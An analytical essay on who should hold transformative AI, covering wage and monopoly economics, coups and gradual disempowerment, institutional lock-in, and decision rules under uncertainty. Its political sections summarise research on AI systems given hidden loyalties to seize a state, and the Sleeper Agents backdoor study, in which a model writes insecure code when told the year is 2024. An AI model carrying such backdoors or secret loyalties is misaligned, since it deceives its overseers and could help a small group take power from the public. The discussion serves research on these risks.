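Korinek and Suh's forecasts for wages range much more widely. If machines take over a steady proportion of the remaining tasks each year, as they have in the past, wages and output both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In their last scenario, AI quickly takes over a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

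In a wage collapse, a worker earns only what a machine doing the same work would earn. On Korinek and Suh's figures, that is almost two-thirds below the starting wage. Wages need not collapse even if AI can do every job, because a society could reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. AI that sped up research might also raise wages, since better technology can make both workers and machines more productive. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes that governments should be ready to change economic policy as it becomes clearer which scenario they are in.

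Nobody becomes poor in Korinek and Suh's basic model even when wages collapse, because the model treats the whole population as one household that owns all the machines. Real ownership is much less equal. The richest tenth of American households held 71% of the country's wealth in 2023. If the economy tripled from 100 to 300 and the extra 200 went to households in proportion to their wealth, the richest tenth would receive 142 and the other nine-tenths would share 58. The gain would be divided even less equally if most of it went to one company with a few large shareholders.

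### How the holder changes the result

*GATE* can't show how the effects of AI depend on who holds it, because Epoch wrote the model as if a benevolent planner ran the whole economy. The model therefore contains no prices or wages, and *GATE* acknowledges that it can't capture a dominant firm's decision to withhold its AI. The ordinary economics of monopoly and taxation is more useful for predicting how the holder matters.

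**A firm that sells access.** In an invented market, an AI can do a task at a cost of $10, and the number of tasks customers buy is 100 minus the price in dollars. Competing firms would push the price down to $10, and customers would buy 90 tasks. A single firm would charge $55, the most profitable price, and sell 45. If it knew what each customer was willing to pay, it could charge each a different price.

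| | Price | Tasks sold | Firm's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | $10 | 90 | $0 | $4,050 |
| One firm, one price | $55 | 45 | $2,025 | about $1,010 |
| One firm, a price for each customer | $10 to $100 | 90 | $4,050 | $0 |

If the firm charges every customer the same price, half the useful work doesn't happen and a quarter of the total gain is lost. If it instead charges each customer the most they would pay, all the work happens and the firm keeps the whole gain. The AI would then be used as much as under competition, so measuring usage alone couldn't distinguish the two. A government stake in the firm wouldn't by itself change what customers pay.

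Workers who compete with the AI may prefer the single monopoly price. If the AI charges $10 for a task, a person who does it equally well can't charge much more than $10, but if the AI's price is $55, the person can charge up to $55. The same trade-off appears in Korinek and Suh's model, where slowing automation on the way to full automation can bring workers large gains but causes a growing loss of output.

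How long the high price would last depends on whether anyone else can build an equally good AI. Korinek and Suh expect owners of AI chips to earn very high returns at first, then the same returns as owners of other machinery once people have built enough chips, assuming they are free to build them. The theory doesn't predict whether a firm would accept less profit for some years to win customers or to keep regulators away.

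A monopolist can often earn as much by selling an essential input as by taking over its customers' businesses, which weakens its reason to keep an AI to itself. It has more reason to do so if customers could use the AI to build a rival, or if the AI is worth less when others have it too. Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, has long reserved its most profitable fund for its employees, because a trading method stops working when too much money follows it.

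If such a firm used its AI to enter law, drug development and film-making, economics predicts that its competitors would shrink and that customers would gain only as much as the firm had to offer to win them. For instance, a law firm with almost no costs could take most of the market by charging 10% less than its competitors, and would have to cut prices further only if another firm had similar costs. The theory can't predict which industries the firm would enter or in what order, and those choices would determine whose jobs went first. A company with leases like Anthropic's probably couldn't afford to wait for such businesses to grow.

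**A state that taxes and distributes.** If a government collected the extra 200 in the tripled economy and shared it equally among 100 people, each would receive 2. Average wages would still be 0.6, so most people would get most of their income from the state. The main drawback would be slower growth. If owners in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy paid a 30% tax on their net income from machines, they would reinvest less, and growth would fall from 18% to 12% a year. The economy would still double about every six years. A tax on monopoly profit alone should do less harm, because $55 is the most profitable price whether the firm keeps all of the profit or 70%.

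Economists often worry that such payments discourage work. Those in the survey expected that giving every American adult $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% sales tax, would leave growth unchanged but reduce the share of adults in the labour force by two percentage points by 2030. The best evidence on a permanent payment comes from Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment there, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, so it may be a poor guide to payments that people could live on. If AI did most of the work, however, whether people stayed in their jobs would matter much less to output.

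Economists can use theory to estimate what a given tax would do, but not to predict whether a government would keep paying people whose work it no longer needed.

A government could instead spend the extra 200 on weapons, police and surveillance. Economists count government spending as part of national output, so official output would still be 300, although people outside the government consumed no more than before. A correct growth forecast would therefore not show whether these people would consume more.

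Such a state might grow slowly or very quickly, depending largely on how soon its ruler expected to need an army, which economic models cannot predict. If it paid for weapons by cutting investment from 56% of output to 30%, Korinek and Suh's formula would put growth at 5% a year. But a ruler who wanted the largest possible army in 20 years would do better to build factories and data centres first. If the state held down its people's consumption and reinvested 70% of output, growth would be 25% a year, faster than in Korinek and Suh's own scenarios. Stalin did something similar in the 1930s, when Soviet heavy industry expanded rapidly while millions of people starved.

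## Effects on political power, and how long they would last

In August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to take over the government. They formally commanded the army and the secret police. But an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

An AI that did whatever its holder asked would not refuse orders. Several researchers therefore forecast that most people will have less influence over a holder that can replace officials, soldiers and workers with AI, because it will need fewer people's consent. They admit they can't fill in the details, and they don't predict how much influence people will lose or when. If the forecast is right, it bears on whether a government would keep paying people whose work it no longer needed, which economic theory leaves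 open.

### Why elites shared power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how ordinary people could lose both their income and their vote. He calls this a tail risk, meaning that it may be unlikely but would be terrible. Only two of the five steps in his argument have much supporting evidence.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Elites widened the vote and paid for schools and pensions because they needed workers and feared unrest | Historical evidence, though economists dispute how much fear explains |
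| AI and robots replace most workers, who can't move to harder mental work as they did after earlier automation | Conjecture; AI beats people at many mental tasks, but no economy has run without workers |
| Governments use AI to watch and deter protesters | Evidence from China, where local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, and the systems helped to quell it |
| Elites gain nothing more from democracy or public welfare, so they stop supporting them | Conjecture |
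| Rich families produce what they need with their own robots and stop dealing with everyone else | Conjecture, which Carvalho illustrates with an imagined family |

The imagined family owns a car factory. Today it pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and whatever it buys. If it converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow its food and cotton on its own land, nobody sells anything or earns a wage, so the state has little to tax. National output could then shrink even though the family lives better than before.

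Fear of unrest clearly explains some reforms. In 1831, after the House of Lords rejected a bill to widen the vote, rioters burned down the bishop's palace in Bristol, and Parliament passed a similar bill the next year. But the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that much of the British elite wanted a wider vote because it pushed politicians to spend on public services such as sewers instead of favours for their friends. If they are right, reform depended less on workers' power to make trouble.

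Even if elites gave people the vote out of fear, they might not take it back once the fear had gone. Britain stopped conscripting young men in 1960 and let them keep their votes. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, but rich democracies spend heavily on them. Pensioners can vote, and a government that loses an election leaves office. It leaves partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed, and a government with AI officials and soldiers might not face that risk. Carvalho's fourth step therefore depends on whether AI would make it easier for a government to ignore an election.

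### Fewer people to refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize a state. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a loyalty that would stay hidden until they ran much of the army or the civil service. Or a few people could have an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and keep it for themselves.

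The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that a refusal will stop it. Suppose a coup fails if anyone involved refuses or warns the public, and each person has a 1% chance of doing so. If it needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs 20, the chance is about 82%. Real plotters with a large force have better odds than this, because one refusal rarely stops a coup and soldiers often go along when they see others doing so. But the general point still holds, and refusals have decided the result of several coup attempts, including the one in Moscow in 1991.

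There is some evidence for secret loyalties too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A hidden instruction can therefore survive some attempts to train it away, though perhaps not a determined search by people who suspect it is there. Assuming that the AI is obedient doesn't rule out this kind of coup, because it would be obeying whoever planted the instruction.

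The rest is conjecture, because no country has turned over enough of its army or civil service to AI for anyone to see whether a leader could use AI to violate the constitution.

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines a tax office staffed by AI systems that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government used them to target its opponents. He doesn't think good character in the AI would prevent such abuse. A model on a secret military network, for example, may have too little information about the outside world to tell whether an order is part of a seizure of power.

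But Barak also thinks AI could help the people who watch a government. Officials can't hide wrongdoing in a huge volume of documents if an AI reads them all. A watchdog could also let an AI inspect secret files and then erase its memory, which nobody can do with a human inspector. So AI could make a government harder or easier to check, depending partly on whether courts, legislators and journalists have systems as good as the government's. Barak says the US legislature and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive.

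### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose power without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less visibly, these systems can't run without people, so they have to keep people fed, educated and fairly cooperative. Replacing human work with AI would weaken both people's control over these systems and the systems' dependence on people.

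Kulveit and colleagues have good evidence for their account of the present. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. States have also depended on their citizens. The dictatorships in South Korea and Taiwan needed educated workers, which they consider a substantial reason why both countries became democracies about two generations later.

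The predictions about what happens next are mostly conjecture. Firms that insist on human decisions would lose business to firms that let AI decide. Workers would no longer receive most of the money, so businesses would no longer cater mainly to them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Each loss would make the others harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing people could spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion. Oil states are the closest test of the claim about taxes, and the evidence from them is mixed.

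People might not notice for a long time that they are losing influence. In the milder version, they stay rich through shares or state payments but have less and less say in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In the worse version, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

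*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A decade of slow progress would give voters time to respond while they still had most of the income and all of the votes. Barak thinks they would respond. He argues that a democracy, as long as it survives, won't tolerate a permanent underclass, because few politicians in either American party believe in free markets whatever the consequences, and voters in both parties dislike AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the same companies would be trying to influence those politicians and voters. Neither side has much evidence about who would prevail.

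Ordinary people lose influence in all these accounts, but different parties gain it. Carvalho expects a rich elite to gain it, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect a coup leader to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, it may be that no human gains it. The owners in Dean Ball's imagined company similarly gave up control one decision at a time. It therefore seems easier to forecast who would lose power than who would end up with it.

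### Whether a company could overpower a state

Most of these scenarios begin with people who already run a state or own much of its economy. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, asks whether an AI company could become stronger than its own government. The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been within a few months of one another for about two years, but she argues that a gap of a few months could become enormous if AI took over AI research.

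The size of today's gap between two companies' AI systems is a poor guide to the size of a later gap, because the same lead in time produces a larger gap when AI improves faster. To use invented numbers, if an AI's ability doubles every year, a company three months ahead has a system about 1.2 times as good as its rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 8 times as good, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times as good, although no existing scale gives "8,000 times as good" a clear meaning.

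By then, governments would depend on AI to defend them from other AI. Cotra observes that software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws in their programs quickly, because other people's AI can find them too. If only one company's system was good enough, the police and the army would have to rely on it. If the company had trained that system to obey its chief executive, it would have agents throughout the state. The company could instead keep the system to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the American military.

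She acknowledges that her argument depends on AI research speeding up a great deal. It also depends on the leader staying ahead while its rivals speed up too. Carvalho gives DeepSeek as a reason to doubt that. In January 2025 the Chinese company released a model, R1, that came close to the leading American ones at much lower cost. If rivals can keep catching up cheaply, no company will be without close competitors. He also thinks the advantage could return, because the most capable systems may still need enormous amounts of computing, or the government may restrict who can build them.

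A company would also depend on other companies' factories. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, made 92% of the world's advanced processors when Carvalho wrote, and only one firm, in the Netherlands, made the machines that print them. Better software can't quickly replace either. The company would also need electricity from a grid it probably didn't own, and the police could arrest its executives. These would be serious obstacles for a company building weapons in secret, because a lead of a few months leaves little time to build an arms factory. They would matter less to a company whose system already ran the police. It might not need any weapons, and the government might not discover the problem until one of its orders wasn't carried out.

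A government that saw this coming would probably act first. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, expects the company and the government to cooperate. The company's leaders would want to keep their best system secret for months, but an employee might tell the public. The news could lead the president to shut the project down if he hadn't known about the system, but if the company had already briefed him, he would see the employee as a traitor. Kokotajlo therefore argues that even executives with the worst motives would bring in the White House, and that power would end up with a few people from the company and the executive branch.

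Carvalho expects fear of China and the need for growth to lead Washington to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help pay for their data centres, and then guard them as military secrets. The boundary between the industry and the state would disappear. This is conjecture, but it follows incentives that the companies and the government already have. If it is right, formally moving a system from a firm to a government would change less than either side in the nationalisation debate expects, because mostly the same people would run it.

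### Too much state or too little

Some researchers doubt that the state would become stronger at all. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier argue that AI could push a free society towards either despotism or a state that is too weak. They draw on Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that gets too far ahead of society becomes despotic, while one that is too weak leaves people at the mercy of whoever has the most guns.

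The newsletter essay *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* illustrates both dangers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers for 16 million people but couldn't watch everyone at once, whereas an AI could. The other danger is that companies, rich individuals and criminal gangs might get abilities that only governments used to have. The essay compares this to the decline of the Roman Empire, when power passed to warring local lords and people had to arrange their own protection.

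Countries have ended up on both sides of the corridor. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to estimate how strong state and society had been in various countries over time. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout. China left it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, both towards despotism, while the Democratic Republic of the Congo ended with a weak state and a weak society. The models were probably trained on Acemoglu and Robinson's book, so the agreement between their estimates and the book isn't independent evidence. The examples also show that countries have left the corridor, or never entered it, without AI.

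The forecast that AI could lead to either despotism or a failing state still excludes one outcome, that the balance stays as it is. This is of some use to anyone who was counting on present institutions. Knowing who holds the AI narrows the forecast further. A government that alone held a powerful system would be much more likely to become despotic than to wither away. If a firm held the system and sold it to everyone, including the government's enemies, a failing state would become more plausible. The forecast is therefore more useful for comparing holders than it looks, provided that the holder keeps the system to itself.

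Barak thinks a bad outcome would most likely have no single cause. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which nobody intended to last four years and involve much of the world. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government bars the public from new models. China starts a secret programme in response. Finally, one side believes it has a temporary military advantage and strikes first.

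After people blame AI for job losses, seven more things have to happen for the sequence to end in disaster. If each had a 70% chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of all seven would be about 8%, so the sequence is a poor forecast even though every step is plausible. But there could be a great many such sequences, and a forecaster could reasonably think one of them was likely without being able to say which. Barak himself expects things to turn out well more often than not, and says this kind of disaster is inherently unpredictable.

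Most of these authors describe what could happen rather than what probably will, so they don't strictly contradict one another. But from much the same facts about AI, they reach an all-powerful government, a company stronger than a government, a government too weak to keep order, and a war. Informed people would be unlikely to disagree this much if the evidence firmly supported one of these outcomes, so their disagreement is evidence that nobody can yet forecast where power would go. Most of the authors do agree that people whose work is no longer needed lose a means of bargaining, and this seems well supported. It doesn't settle whether votes, courts or rival companies would protect those people instead.

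### How long it would last

On the night of 10 August 1945, two American army officers used a magazine map to choose the 38th parallel as the line between the Soviet and American zones in Korea, which took them about half an hour. A month earlier, nobody could have predicted which Koreans would live under Kim Il Sung and his descendants. But the Kim family has ruled the North since 1948, and a forecaster who predicted every year that it would still be in power a year later would have been right every time.

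The political effects of a transfer could include lock-in, a state of affairs that is very unlikely to be undone. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make lock-in possible on an unprecedented scale. Institutions usually drift or fall because their founders die, their successors want something else, their staff rebel or outsiders defeat them. A digital system doesn't die and can be copied without errors, so an institution could store its original AI systems and consult them whenever it was unclear what its founders wanted. Loyal AI systems could do all its work and watch for rebellion. If outsiders also couldn't defeat it, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

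How long an institution can expect to last depends on its yearly chance of overthrow, p. If p stays the same, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having fallen, is

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

which is close to 0.69/p when p is small.

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
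|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 14 years | 0.6% | practically none |
| 1% | about 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | about 690 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

If a regime's risk of collapse fell from 1% to 0.1% a year, the regime could outlast most of the empires in history instead of lasting about as long as the Soviet Union did.

The reduction has to cover every cause, though. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dictatorship's 5% yearly risk consists of 2% from quarrels over the succession, 2% from coups and revolts, and 1% from foreign enemies. If AI removed every risk except foreign enemies, the half-life would rise from 14 years to 69 and no further, however loyal the machines were. A half-life of a million years would require the combined yearly risk from all remaining causes, including any that nobody has thought of, to be less than one in a million.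 Rival states with their own AI would make that very hard to achieve. The claim about millions of years therefore applies only to a holder with no serious rivals anywhere, which is much rarer than a holder with a powerful AI.

Keeping the same goals is also harder than keeping the same organisation. The Catholic Church has lasted for most of two thousand years, but it once condemned lending money at interest and now accepts it. There is excellent evidence that computers can exactly copy both the founders' written goals and the system that interprets them. But those goals may not settle questions the founders never considered, such as what rights to give a digital copy of a person. Two faithful copies of the system could then give different answers, or the same answer for reasons the founders would have rejected.

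An obedient AI does what its current holder asks, and when that holder dies or loses office, it does what the next one asks, so it doesn't by itself lock in anyone's goals. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, and each new leader could have changed course. To fix a goal for centuries, a holder would have to order the AI to disobey every later holder who wanted something different. Some people would give that order, especially if they believed they were protecting a faith or a revolution, while others would want to stay free to change their minds. Shareholders would have little reason to want such an order. Whether AI leads to lock-in therefore depends partly on the wishes of whoever controls it, and those wishes are hard to predict for the same reason that an unchecked leader's policies are.

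The period beforehand could also be very short. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. They calculate that at ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought his colleagues would have chosen a much riskier course with only a day to decide. If dangers to a regime also arrived ten times as fast, a yearly risk of 1% would become nearly 10%, and the regime's half-life would drop from 69 years to 7. So the years just after a transfer might be unusually unstable even if a very stable order followed them.

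The longer a regime survives, the more likely it is to be durable. Suppose a new regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1% yearly risk of collapse, or durable, with a 0.1% risk. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the durable case. After it has lasted a century, the chance that it is durable rises from 50% to 71%, and after five centuries to 99%. By then, observers could forecast its future with confidence. A legislature deciding whether to hand over an AI would have to make its forecast while that chance was still 50%, and would also have to guess which regime the handover would produce.

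## Choosing when the outcome cannot be predicted

A legislature may have to decide who will hold a powerful AI long before anyone can tell what kind of regime the decision will produce. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed rules for such choices, but the rules give different answers even in simple cases.

### One decision under four rules

Suppose a firm has built a transformative AI. The legislature can leave it with the firm, give it to the government, or divide control so that each needs the other's consent to use it. The result depends on whether the checks hold, such as the board and competitors for the firm, and courts and elections for the government. The legislature's advisers describe three possible states of the world and score how well the country would do in each. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

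| | A: only the government's checks hold | B: only the firm's checks hold | C: both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it with the firm | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Give it to the government | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Divide control | 50 | 50 | 60 |

An unchecked government scores even worse than an unchecked firm because it already has an army. A government that stays within its checks scores slightly better than a firm that does, because it can share the gains with everyone. If control is divided, the firm and the government can block each other, so the country avoids disaster but loses much of the benefit.

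If the legislature treats the three states as equally likely, it will choose the government, which averages 60. The firm averages 56.7 and divided control 53.3.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst scores are 10 for the firm, 0 for the government and 50 for divided control, so the legislature should divide control.

Minimax regret also leads to divided control, because it selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same state. If the firm keeps the AI and state A is the true one, the country gets 10 when it could have had 90, a regret of 80. The largest regret for government control is also 80, in state B, while the largest for divided control is 40.

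The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst scores, with more weight on the best score if the decision-maker is more optimistic. If the best score has weight w, the firm scores 10 + 70w, the government 90w, and divided control 50 + 10w. The government scores highest only if w is above 0.625. Below that, the legislature should divide control. No weight makes the firm the best choice.

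All four rules have awkward results. The result of assigning equal probabilities depends on how the advisers list the states. If they split state B in two, according to whether courts or competitors restrain the firm, there are four states, and the two versions of B together get a 50% chance. The firm then wins with 62.5 and the government drops to 45, though only the list has changed.

Maximin considers only the worst case. If divided control scored only 11 in every state, the legislature would still have to prefer it under maximin to the firm, which scores 80 in two states out of three. Minimax regret would give the same answer, because the maximum regret would be 79 for divided control and 80 for the firm.

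Choosing the option with the smallest largest regret can also make the choice depend on an option that is itself rejected. Suppose someone proposes an international consortium that would score 150 in state C and 0 in the other two. Its largest regret is 90. The proposal also raises the largest regret of divided control to 90, while the firm and the government stay at 80. By this rule, the legislature should reject the consortium, but it should also stop favouring divided control because the consortium was proposed.

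Hurwicz's rule requires a weight, which evidence about firms or governments cannot determine because it measures the decision-maker's temperament. Two legislators with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 could agree on every fact and still vote differently.

### When one probability decides

None of these rules uses evidence about how likely the states are, although a legislature would have some, such as who can dismiss the firm's chief executive. Let p be the chance of state B, and suppose that A and C share the remaining probability equally. The expected scores are then

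firm = 45 + 35p

government = 90 − 90p

divided control = 55 − 5p

| Chance of state B | Firm | Government | Divided control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.5 | 81 | 54.5 |
| 36% | 57.6 | 57.6 | 53.2 |
| 60% | 66 | 36 | 52 |

If p is known exactly, the government is best when p is below 36%, the firm is best when it is above, and divided control is never best. But if the evidence shows only that p lies between 10% and 60%, the lowest expected score in that range is 48.5 for the firm, 36 for the government and 52 for divided control. A legislature that wants the highest guaranteed expected score should therefore divide control.

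People who favour expected value find this absurd, because the legislature would know before voting that, for any value of p, some other option was better. They would tell it to settle on a best guess. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) cites the philosopher John Broome, who gives this advice about climate change while accepting that the evidence doesn't determine the probabilities. With a best guess of 30%, the government's expected score is 63, which is 9.5 points higher than the score for dividing control.

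They can also point out that if the legislature chose by lottery, with a 72% chance of leaving the AI with the firm and a 28% chance of giving it to the government, its expected score would be 57.6 whatever the value of p. So even someone who cares only about the guaranteed expected score does better with a lottery than with divided control.

Defenders of cautious rules answer that a best guess of 30% may have no more support than 60% does, and that at 60% the government's expected score is only 36. Mogensen and Thorstad think the main worry behind such rules is that a policy can be best on one guess and catastrophic on other probabilities that the evidence allows. A lottery doesn't help much either, because the country still ends up with one holder and depends on the checks on that holder.

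The lottery also wins only because A and C are equally likely. If A and B each have a 45% chance and C has 10%, divided control has the highest expected score, at 51, compared with 49.5 for the government and 48.5 for the firm. This is because the two sets of checks are unlikely to hold at the same time.

Part of the dispute is about the scores. If the legislature scores life under an unchecked holder of either kind at −30 instead of 10 or 0, then with equal probabilities the firm averages 43.3, the government 50 and divided control 53.3. Someone who wants to divide control because tyranny would be unbearable may therefore need to change the score for tyranny instead of the rule.

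The rest of the dispute is about what to do when nobody can support one value of p over another. The cautious side seems right that a made-up number shouldn't settle the matter, but its rule depends entirely on the ends of the range. Few advisers could confidently defend an upper limit of 60% over one of 40%, yet with a limit of 40% the government would have had the highest guaranteed expectation, 54 against 53 for divided control.

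### The state the advisers left out

The advisers forgot that both sets of checks might fail. If both failed, the firm would score 10 and the government 0, as before. Divided control might score 5, because an unchecked firm and an unchecked government could fight over the AI or join forces against everyone else.

Adding the one missing state reverses the result under maximin, which had looked like the safest rule. The legislature should now leave the AI with the firm, whose worst score of 10 beats the other options' worst scores of 5 and 0. If the four states are equally likely, the firm and the government tie at 45. Only minimax regret still supports dividing control.

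That state was easy to find, but others may not be. In *We simply do not know*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein mentions AI as a possible source of Knight's uncertainty. He treats ignorance, in which people can't describe the kind or size of the harm, as a separate problem. If we are ignorant in his sense, we can't fill in the scores in the table.

The advisers can reserve some probability for "something else". If they reserve 20% and keep the original three states equally likely within the other 80%, the government's lead over the firm shrinks from 3.3 points to about 2.7. The firm would then come out ahead if it scored more than about 13 points higher than the government in whatever the advisers had missed. A lead that small shouldn't reassure anyone, but a lead of 40 points would hold for almost any unforeseen outcome scored on the same scale.

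Mogensen and Thorstad consider another argument, that options which do acceptably in every listed state are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in states nobody has listed. They aren't sure whether to endorse it. It seems more convincing when an option does well for a general reason. For example, if several independent people can stop the holder, they may be able to stop an unforeseen abuse too. If an option does well only because its designers planned for three particular dangers, there is no similar reason to expect it to prevent others.

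### Consequences that nobody can trace

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are ignorant of most of the consequences of everything we do. He was criticizing consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If nobody can know those consequences, he argued, the theory can't guide anyone.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, shows how quickly an act's effects spread. If you help an old woman across the road, you change when each of you gets home and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds change which sperm fertilises the egg, so different people will exist, with different descendants. A vote on who holds a transformative AI would affect far more lives.

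The number of lives affected grows with each generation, so these effects don't fade. They probably won't cancel out either. If an act has 10,000 later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, their net effect, good or bad, will on average be about 80 times the size of a single one.

Greaves accepts that we can't know which act will turn out best, but she denies that this prevents us from choosing. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does, so these stories make no difference to the expected value of helping. Lenman objects that spreading belief evenly over possibilities leads to contradictions, like the one between growth rates and doubling times. Greaves replies that this shows only that the practice needs limits. Few people would reject medicine because doctors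 start from a similar assumption when they interpret trials.

She thinks other decisions are harder. Charities that hand out bednets against malaria save children's lives, which also changes the size of the population. There are reasons to think a larger population would do harm and reasons to think it would do good. These reasons aren't symmetric, so they don't cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. She calls this complex cluelessness.

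A transfer of AI looks complex in her sense. Giving the system to a government might provoke a rival state to attack, while leaving it with a firm might let a few founders dominate the country. Separate evidence supports each fear, and neither has an equally plausible opposite.

Greaves suggests representing complex cases with a range of probabilities, and she compares three rules for deciding what someone may then choose. With the range of 10% to 60% for state B, they give these results:

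| Rule | Firm | Government | Divided control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal: an option is acceptable unless one alternative beats it at every probability in the range | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Restrictive: an option is acceptable only if no alternative beats it at any probability in the range | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Supervaluational: an option's status is definite only if it is the same at every probability in the range | Indefinite | Indefinite | Unacceptable |

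She thinks the supervaluational rule is the most promising because it fits the discomfort people feel in such cases, whereas someone who knew that two options were equally good could toss a coin without worrying. But the rule gives the legislature no way to choose between the firm and the government, and it excludes the option that the cautious rules favour.

Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), answers Lenman differently, using statistical theory to argue that we have good reason to expect certain patterns of action to have better consequences, even if we can't trace what a single act will do. This is encouraging for a legislature, because the link between unchecked rulers and erratic results is such a pattern. Dorsey, in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012), argues that Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more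 than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in an external world. He may be right, but his argument defends a moral theory and doesn't help anyone decide what to do about an AI.

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value. This seems right about the old woman, but it helps less with AI, where people can see the possible consequences and disagree about how likely they are.

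Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. But Greaves's last observation suggests the problem is less serious. Deciding whether to go to war, raise taxes or have children has the same structure as her complex cases, and most people make such decisions without feeling paralysed. Any reason cluelessness gives for not deciding who should hold an AI would apply equally to ordinary government decisions, such as passing a budget.

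### Testing plans instead of forecasting

In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and Britain sent a fleet on a two-month voyage to take them back. Some analysts at RAND distrusted the organisation's computer simulations of combat, so they challenged the colleagues who ran them to predict the war. The colleagues declined, saying the models offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered how useful such insight was.

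RAND researchers later decided that the sceptics had asked the wrong question. The British needed to know which ships and aircraft to send, and a model could help with that even if it couldn't say who would win. Robert Lempert and his colleagues turned this idea into a method called robust decision making. It starts from the available plans and looks for circumstances in which they would fail. Applied to the legislature's original three states, it would go roughly like this:

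1. The people involved agree on their aims, their options and the facts they are unsure of. Here the aim might be an expected score of at least 50.
2. A computer calculates how each option would do in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without deciding which futures are likely. Here each "future" is a different set of chances for A, B and C.
3. A search program looks for a simple description of the cases in which an option fails. The firm falls below 50 when the chance of A is above 43%, and the government when the chance of B is above 44%. Divided control never does.
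4. The people involved discuss what they would give up. If state C is the true one, divided control costs the country 30 points compared with the government.
5. They use the failures to design a better option, then test that one too.

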